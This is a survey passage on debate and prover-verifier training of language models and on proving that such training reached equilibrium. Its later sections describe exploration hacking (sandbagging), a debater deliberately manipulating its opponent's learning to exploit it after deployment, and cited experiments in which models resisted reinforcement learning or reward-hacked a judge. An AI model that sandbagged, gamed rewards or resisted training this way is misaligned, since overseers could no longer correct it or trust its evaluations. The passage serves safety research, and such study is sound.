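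*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches the equilibrium of a regularized zero-sum game. The guarantee is for the best iterate, which means that at least one strategy used during training is close to that equilibrium, though not necessarily the last. A developer could find that strategy in a small game by calculating the exploitability of each checkpoint. Doing this for debate would require finding the best possible opponent for each checkpoint, which is as hard as the training problem itself.

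## Language models trained as provers, verifiers and debaters

Nobody can calculate a language model's exploitability exactly, but researchers can test for equilibrium by freezing one player and training a new opponent against it to see whether the new opponent gets a higher reward than the original. Most experiments with language models in these games instead measure outcomes such as how often a judge picks the right answer or how often a model beats earlier versions of itself.

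### Who commits first

The first experiments used networks much smaller than language models. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed a game in which a verifier answers yes-or-no questions, and its reward rises with the probability it assigns to the correct answer. A more powerful prover sends the verifier a message, and the prover's reward rises with the probability the verifier assigns to yes, whether or not yes is correct. The designer wants the verifier to accept every true claim and no false one. Whether it does so in equilibrium depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

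| Order of commitment | Equilibrium play |
|---|---|
| Verifier, then prover | Always the protocol that the designer wants |
| Both at once | That protocol, or one in which the verifier ignores all messages |
| Prover, then verifier | The messages carry no information |
| Verifier sees the question before it commits | The verifier outputs the answer and learns no method of checking |

A prover that leads fails because of its loss function, the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to yes. Suppose half the correct answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier learns to read them, and the prover's loss is zero on half the questions and infinite on the others. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier gives yes a probability of one half and the loss is about 0.69 on every question, so a leading prover does best by sending noise. In prover–estimator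 debate, the prover can lead without this problem because the protocol rewards it for exposing estimates that are too high or too low, not for getting a yes.

Anil and colleagues also proved results about learning in a very small version of the game. The input is 0 or 1, and the prover wants the verifier to say 1. The prover can send the message "1" only if the input is 1 and "0" only if it is 0, but it can send any of several meaningless messages on either input. If both players learn by gradient descent at the same time, with some entropy regularization for the verifier, they reach the desired protocol from any starting point where the prover uses every message. If the prover leads, gradient descent ends with the prover sending only meaningless messages.

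Anil and colleagues then tested for equilibrium directly by freezing the verifier and continuing to train the prover, because high accuracy during training may only mean that the verifier has learned to recognise patterns in one prover's messages. They also optimised individual messages to make the verifier answer yes. In one task, the verifier has to identify the colour of a small plus sign but can look at only part of the image, and the prover sends it a location to look at. All of this verifier's yes answers were correct against the retrained prover, and 99% were correct against the optimised messages. In the same tests, none of the yes answers from a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover were correct.

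### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the prover-verifier game to models from the GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems with known answers. One prover network plays both a helpful and a sneaky role. It earns a reward for convincing a smaller verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The verifier learns from labelled solutions to tell correct from incorrect.

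Each round starts from the original weights of both networks. The verifier first trains on solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, and a new prover then trains against it with PPO. Training the verifier on all earlier provers, instead of only the latest one, guards against the failure that Irving and colleagues feared, in which a player forgets how to handle a trick it no longer encounters.

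Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions, and the helpful prover solved more problems. People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

The sneaky prover's slower progress might have come from sharing weights with the helpful one. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to fool a frozen verifier, using three different rewards. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps once the verifier had trained beyond the initial round. Against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the attacks kept succeeding until round 4. The experiment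 measures how much training a successful attack needs, a practical substitute for exploitability, but it does not rule out other kinds of attack or attacks trained for longer.

Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had as much compute as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause of either result.

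They also prove a theorem that links sound checking to equilibria in which the verifier leads. One of its conditions is that any solution that fits the prover's role must earn more than any solution that does not. The reward that worked best breaks this condition, because it gave the minimum score to every solution that the verifier found less convincing than average, even if the solution fitted the role. A reward closer to the theorem did worse. The researchers suspect that it led the two roles to develop different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to check the mathematics.

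The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, but people found that model's solutions hard to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss of accuracy by having a solver find the answer and a separate translator turn it into a proof for the verifier. The translator has a faithful role and a sneaky role.

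### When the verifier learns from its own correct guesses

In these games the prover sends a single message, but *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. The paper shows that the match Anil and colleagues found between equilibria and valid proofs holds only when the players' strategies are restricted. Its own protocol restores the match, but the verifier has to commit to a strategy first and minimise its error on the worst possible input, whereas ordinary training minimises average error. The verifier's gradient should also account for the prover's reaction, which requires second derivatives that are infeasible to compute for a large network. The experiments leave out both the worst-case objective and the second-derivative calculation.

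In the larger experiment, GPT-4o models acted as provers and GPT-4o-mini models as verifiers. The task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug. The models trained for eight rounds by expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on a selection of its own transcripts. The two protocols in which the verifier questions one or two provers raised test accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. Debate and the other protocols improved it less.

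Debate verifiers and verifiers trained alone rejected too many programs, and training made this worse because it used only transcripts in which the verifier had guessed correctly. If a verifier can't tell good programs from bad ones and accepts 20% of each, only 20% of its correct guesses are acceptances, even though half the programs are good. Training on those transcripts therefore reinforces its tendency to reject. Hammond and Adam-Day countered this by replacing the verifier's guess with the true answer in some transcripts, less often as training went on.

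This change improved the worst-case performance of every protocol, measured by running each test case ten times and counting the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. The test used the provers from training, so it does not show whether a new prover could fool the verifier more often.

### Debaters trained by self-play

All these verifiers learned from correct labels. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) rewarded debaters only for convincing a judge. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated questions about short stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The researchers assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, so the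 experiment tests whether training debaters to win makes the judge more accurate, but not whether debaters learn to choose the honest side.

At each turn in training, a debater produced two alternative speeches, and the rest of the debate played out after each. The model then learned, under a KL penalty, to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. Training ran for two iterations, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches.

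The starting model won 31% of its debates against other checkpoints, and the final one won 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points on 433 test questions. When the researchers trained a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent, it became more persuasive but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words as the starting model, while the model trained without an opponent quoted fewer.

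Rebuttals made little difference. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where it read arguments for both sides from models that never saw each other's speeches. Debates with a single turn, in which neither side could respond, were just as informative. If a speech is equally persuasive whatever the opponent says, each debater has one strategy that is best against every opponent, so nothing causes cycling. The steady rise in win rates is therefore weak evidence about debates in which the best argument depends on the other side's, as in the hidden-flaw game.

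Arnesen and colleagues tested whether debating skill carried over to another judge. The debaters' win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge correlated at 0.98 with those under the training judge, compared with 0.51 for models trained to persuade without an opponent. But the opponents in the tournament were all checkpoints from the same training run. The results were also summarised with Elo ratings, which give each checkpoint a single number and so cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training a new opponent to beat the final debater would have been a stricter test.

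### A critic that learned to exploit the judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics. The same network plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes that her answer is correct, and Bob's is the remaining share. The judge stays fixed during training, and the correct answers are used only to measure the results.

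For comparison, the researchers trained Alice alone against the same judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. In debate, this correlation held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
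|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded by the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Staying near the peak is probably more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on Alice's solutions, so slower learning could explain some of this steadiness, but it would not explain the higher peak.

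These results depend on a 150-word limit on Bob's critiques. In early experiments without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Training increased Bob's reward as it should, but with this judge the game did not have the equilibrium its designers wanted. When Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, Alice also has little incentive to be right. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them, and they acknowledge that short critiques can leave out explanations that would help the judge.

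They describe a similar experiment from the same year by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic again learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In that experiment, the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and the researchers limited the length of its private reasoning.

One of Kenton and colleagues' prompts told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but under the rewards he loses votes whenever he convinces the judge that Alice is right, so training discourages him from following that instruction. The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which Alice and Bob exploited sooner, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique made up for this.

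The reported accuracy, rewards and judge correlations come from the two roles training together. They show that the pair stayed in a useful state for many steps, but don't measure how much a new critic could gain against the final Alice.

### Verifiers paid for accuracy

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related process, which is not zero-sum, for training a model to write mathematical proofs. A verifier lists the flaws in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to a human expert's, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws.

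The researchers responded by training a third model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws the verifier reported were real, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Part of the increase could reflect the verifier learning to get higher ratings from the meta-verifier without writing better analyses.

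A third reward trains the model that writes the proofs. The model submits each proof with a self-assessment, and 76% of the reward depends on the proof and 24% on the assessment. If the proof is worthless, the model earns up to 0.24 for rating it worthless and nothing for rating it perfect. An honest assessment of a bad proof therefore earns more than a false one, as long as the verifier scores the proof correctly.

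Li and colleagues call this a debate-like training protocol, but the verifier is not rewarded for making the proof writer lose. It receives full reward for recognising a correct proof and less for inventing a flaw in one. A critic in the hidden-flaw game has no such incentive to be careful when the prover is honest. However, the verifier needs labelled proofs, and the labels have to keep up as the proofs improve.

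In the last two training iterations, the models labelled the proofs themselves. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked its objections. A proof counted as correct if the meta-verifier upheld none of them, so a flaw that the verifier missed in every run would have produced a wrong label. Shao and colleagues report that, in spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

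Using a large amount of computation for each problem, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results are more convincing than scores from the model's own verifier. They show that the process produced a strong proof writer, but not how the final verifier would fare against a model trained specifically to fool it.

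### An attempt at prover–estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first complete training run of prover–estimator debate. They conclude that the run exposes a fundamental mismatch between the protocol's incentives and gradient-based training.

The prover and the estimator began as separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The prover had to defend an answer to a QuALITY question. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

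Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each iteration. The estimator trained in every iteration to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the true answer, coded as 1 or 0. The prover trained in every fifth iteration using GRPO, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating and showed no clear improvement, though it was perhaps slightly steadier than in a run without training. Its accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed near 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model hardly changed. Runs with 3 and 8 billion parameters also had noisy Brier scores and prover rewards near zero. The largest run took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims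 were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 0.5.

An accuracy of 0.6 is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many subclaims were true. If 60% were, an estimator could reach 0.6 by calling all of them true. The paper also does not report how often the trained system answered new questions correctly, or any results for the two baselines it describes, a model that answers directly and an ordinary debate.

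These measurements show that learning failed, not that an equilibrium was unstable. To show instability, researchers would need a pair of models that reached or started near an equilibrium and then moved away from it. This prover stayed close to a model that had never learned the game. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

The prover had little opportunity to learn. It updated once every five iterations, which allows at most 20 updates in 100 iterations and 24 in the longest run. A strategy that the prover uses 1% of the time would appear in only about 3% of groups of three debates. Policy gradient is also slow to make such a rare strategy common, and the KL penalty slowed the prover's learning further.

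The estimator's training also departed from the protocol's zero-sum reward. Guan and Hou gave the estimator a correct label for each subclaim in its training data. A Brier score rewards honest probabilities whatever the prover does, so the estimator faced a simpler problem than the one in the theory. It still failed to improve, which suggests a lack of ability or noisy labels, since it had no strategic reason to give bad estimates.

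This evidence does not establish the abstract's claim that the agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or collapsed into uninformative equilibria. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have moved away from the original model and earned positive rewards, but the logs show neither. Estimates near 0.5 do look uninformative, but an untrained estimator that can't follow the story would also produce them. No new prover or estimator was trained to test whether either side could do better, so the run does not show that the pair had reached any equilibrium.

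The paper also gives conflicting explanations for the failures. Its discussion calls them structural and not a matter of scale, but its list of limitations says that small models, shallow debates and poor subclaims probably contributed. The second explanation fits the results better, because a model that can't write relevant subclaims does not meet the conditions the theorems require for honesty to be rewarded.

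The run does show that alternating updates are not enough to get the protocol started with weak models. Guan and Hou suggest a more gradual approach for future work. Researchers would first make sure the labels are reliable, then collect coherent subclaims and train the estimator on them until its probabilities are accurate. They would next train the prover against the frozen estimator, and only then train the two together. They would leave obfuscated arguments, which the original run did not test, until last.

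## The debate safety case: showing that training reached equilibrium

None of the language-model experiments showed that the debaters had reached an equilibrium, yet a developer who relies on debate's guarantees would have to show this before deployment. Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might do so. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, concerns an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works for about 12 hours in an offline datacentre and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results.

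The argument has four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Theorems about debate support the second claim, and the first has to connect those theorems to training. At a global equilibrium, neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy, even a very different one. Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three parts: networks of a realistic size can play such an equilibrium, training has settled at a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately global. A proof could establish the first part, and diminishing returns from training are evidence for the second. They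 have only weak evidence for the third, such as fast algorithms for leader–follower games with payoff tables small enough to write down, and they call the missing evidence a major gap.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires. An agent that takes 1,000 actions per run with a 1% error rate makes ten errors per run on average, so the setting is safe only if sabotage takes considerably more than ten. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as it could. The developer also needs evidence that errors do not cluster, because the same rate over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions, which could all occur in one run.

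### Retraining during deployment

A system may behave differently after deployment because its tasks change, or because it behaves well only when it believes it is in training. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to keep training it. Debates would evaluate every answer and action, and developers would update the models every $k$ steps. If the reward perfectly matched what the developers want, the total loss over $T$ steps, compared with an aligned system, would be of order

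$$\rho k\sqrt{T},$$

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost. This ρ has nothing to do with the stability factor of an argument, which has the same symbol in prover–estimator debate.

With $k=100$, the average loss per step is about ρ after 10,000 steps and 0.1ρ after a million, ignoring constants. The full bound has a second term, $\rho\varepsilon' T$, because debate is not a perfect objective. If ε′ is 0.05, the bound on the average loss never falls below 0.05ρ. The method therefore suits only settings where no single decision can do much damage. The first claim is also still needed, because a network that avoids better strategies may not have the low regret that the bound assumes.

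### Why a flat reward curve is weak evidence

Reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour that a model tries. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes how a model could exploit this by giving very low probability to high-reward actions, so that training never samples and reinforces them. Policy gradient is slow to strengthen any rare strategy, but in exploration hacking the model keeps the strategy rare on purpose.

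Suppose the critic in version one of the hidden-flaw game can recognise flaws in both places but never checks place 2. The prover learns to hide every flaw there and earns 1 per debate, the most it can. The critic earns −1 and never tries the check that would earn it 2. Both reward curves are flat, although play is far from equilibrium. In this small game, a developer could notice that the critic is earning less than its equilibrium payoff of 0.5, but nobody knows the equilibrium payoff of a real debate.

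*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as a model rarely producing the desired behaviour on some of its training tasks despite being capable of it. This capability distinguishes exploration hacking from a lack of skill. A developer might detect it by rewording the task or slightly changing the model's weights.

The reward curve can also rise. Jang and colleagues describe models that improve only to a mediocre level, and models that earn nearly the maximum reward while avoiding the particular strategies the developer wanted. Evidence that a model has not given up any reward would not rule out the second kind. Buhl and colleagues can accept this only because they assume that the developer can mostly trust the reward, so that a model that maximises it is honest.

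The debate safety case identifies exploration hacking as the main obstacle to reaching the global equilibrium, but describes this as mostly a hunch. Training could also stop at a poor local solution, and learners can cycle or drift without intending to resist training.

### Exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues use the term "exploration guarantee" for evidence that a model is not giving up reward. They do not yet know how to obtain a reliable guarantee, but they list several ideas. One idea is to use model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour.

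| Proposed evidence | What it would measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration predictor | A second model's forecast of the reward that further exploration would bring | The predictor may have no examples of strategies that the first model always avoids |
| Best of $n$ attempts | What a trusted model achieves when it can keep its best attempt | The trusted model may not know the strategies that a stronger model avoids |
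| Formal explanations of the network's internals | Whether training settled because of equilibrium or because of poor exploration | The explanation may omit the mechanism that matters |
| Perturbation analysis | Whether some additional training data would raise the reward unusually much | An undertrained model could look the same, and deliberate avoidance might not show up |
| Model organisms | Whether methods that force exploration work on models trained to avoid it | Avoidance that arises naturally may be harder to overcome |

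For example, if a trusted critic finds a decisive objection in 1% of its attempts, the best of 300 attempts will include one about 95% of the time. If the trained critic finds such objections much less often, it is probably earning less reward than it could. If it does equally well, the developer learns only that the trained critic has reached the trusted critic's level. The comparison can also raise false alarms, because the best-scoring attempts may include spurious objections that fooled the judge.

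In a blog post version of the sketch, UK AISI adds that it strongly expects exploration guarantees to require new methods for examining a model's internals.

### Freezing one debater

The remaining proposal comes closest to the definition of equilibrium. The developer freezes Alice and continues to train Bob. If Alice's reward does not fall significantly, Buhl and colleagues take this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

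But the test measures how much a better Bob could take from Alice, not how much Alice could gain by playing differently. In the example above, if the developer freezes the critic that never checks place 2 and trains the prover further, the critic passes, because the prover already earns the maximum and the critic's reward stays at −1. But if the developer freezes the prover and trains a new critic, that critic can learn to check place 2 and gain 3. A developer therefore needs both tests. In a zero-sum game, the largest possible gains in the two tests add up to the duality gap.

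The choice of new opponent also matters. The original critic can keep avoiding place 2 even if the developer continues to train it. A critic trained from a different model may not avoid place 2, but it may also be less skilled than the original.

Even a good search gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the search finds an opponent that gains 0.2, the best possible opponent gains at least 0.2. If it finds no opponent that gains anything, either none exists or the search missed it.

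Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much such searches miss. Once one player is frozen, the other faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. Their opponent combines a neural network with a search that can consult the frozen player's strategy. They compared it with an older search method that uses hand-written poker knowledge, on simple poker strategies whose weaknesses they could calculate:

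| Frozen player | Share of possible gain found by the learned opponent | Share found by the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 99% | 65% |

Each method missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost completely, so a developer should try several kinds of opponent and use the largest gain that any of them achieves.

Matches against a fixed opponent can be even more misleading. In a small poker game, one of Timbers and colleagues' trained players lost 0.72 per game to a strong opponent but would have lost about 2.4 to the best possible one. They also suggest recording how much training an opponent needs to exploit a player, because a strong chess player with one obscure weakness can be as exploitable as one who always resigns.

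In prover–estimator debate, freezing the estimator is less informative than freezing the prover. A new prover might exploit the frozen estimator even at the theorem's equilibrium, because the estimator only has to answer the prover it was trained against. A fair test would train a new estimator for each new prover, which would repeat much of the original training.

The required precision is also demanding. The earlier example needed training to come within about 0.00004 of equilibrium. If rewards vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.3, reducing the standard error to half that amount would take about 225 million debates, even with a perfect opponent.

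### Players who anticipate learning

A debater might also plan around how its opponent learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that a strategic player can secure close to its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The player repeats its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly best. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose one only rarely.

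In some games the strategic player can do better by changing strategy over time. The table shows an example adapted from Deng and colleagues, with the strategic player's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg payoff is 0, because the learner switches to Middle if the strategic player commits to Bottom more than half the time. Suppose instead that the strategic player chooses Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, and that the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. After the first half, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the strategic player switches to Bottom, Left's total falls below Right's within a few rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its total doesn't catch up with Right's until the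 end, so the learner chooses Right for almost all of the second half. The strategic player averages about 1 per round.

The learner has almost no ordinary regret, since no single action would have earned much more. Its swap regret is about 495, because it would have earned that much more by playing Middle every time it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with low swap regret prevents its opponent from making such gains. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. If an algorithm can have swap regret $R$, there is a game in which a strategic opponent earns $R/2$ more than its total Stackelberg payoff.

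If the learner also has private information, low swap regret for each piece of information separately is not enough to prevent exploitation. Mansour and colleagues define a stronger condition that is sufficient, and *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) proves that a broad class of algorithms that don't meet this condition can be exploited.

A strategic player may need exponentially many rounds to discover its Stackelberg strategy through play against some no-regret learners, according to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023). *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that when there are two or more learners, the player may earn less than its Stackelberg payoff.

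In a zero-sum game, planning against a no-regret learner has limited benefit, because the learner keeps its opponent's average payoff close to the equilibrium value. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) shows how to compute a nearly optimal plan against a learner that follows replicator dynamics, and bounds the plan's payoff. Under that bound, a critic with two options and a learning rate of 0.1 loses at most about 7 units of payoff in total relative to the equilibrium value, however long training lasts.

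This limit no longer applies once the critic stops learning. Suppose the prover in version two of the hidden-flaw game knows that training has ten rounds left. The critic checks each place equally often and uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw in place 1 in every remaining round, it loses about 13 in total, but the critic ends up checking place 1 in 95% of debates. After deployment, the prover can hide flaws in place 2 and gain about 0.86 per debate. It recovers its losses after about 15 debates and keeps gaining as long as the critic stays frozen. Continued training would end this advantage, but if the critic updates only every 100 debates, the prover could gain about 86 before the critic starts to adapt.

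Ordinary policy gradient would not favour this plan, because the preparatory lies lose. To follow it, the prover would have to understand its training and care about what happens afterwards. UK AISI points out that training can change a debater's goals, so a debater that knows this may want to avoid being changed. A critic with that motive might withhold a winning objection and accept the lower reward. The theorems about two separate players do not cover a debater that plans around its own updates. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that models could cause harm in this way even if every policy that maximises the reward is safe.

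### Experiments on resisting training

*Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities* (Braun, Jang and colleagues, 2025) began to study models' resistance to reinforcement learning, and Jang and colleagues extended the work in 2026. They trained 14-billion-parameter models to underperform on certain tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore their performance. Some models kept underperforming, including some that did so only in particular contexts. Models trained less strongly to underperform recovered, and models that had only been told to underperform generally did too.

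The models found it harder to resist training on tasks that gave partial credit, because slightly different attempts then earn different rewards and training has something to reinforce. Another model monitoring them detected the behaviour, partly because they reasoned openly about underperforming. The experiments used one family of models and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, so stronger or different training might have overcome the resistance.

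They also tested existing frontier models without training them to resist. When the instructions contained little information about training, exploration hacking was rare. With more information and encouragement, some models reasoned about avoiding updates and performed worse. In another test, models found information about their training in files. A judge model classified about 18% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23% when they contained the most. These tests included no reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether the models could have kept up the behaviour during training. LessWrong's *Exploration Hacking* page lists a September 2026 post on initial experiments in debate itself.

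In Jang and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on examples of good performance quickly restored the suppressed abilities, because it doesn't depend on what the model chooses to try. In debate, the developer would need examples of the objections a critic is withholding, and may not have any. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that a model might perform well on tasks it recognises as training, such as those with easily checked answers, and continue to underperform on the rest.
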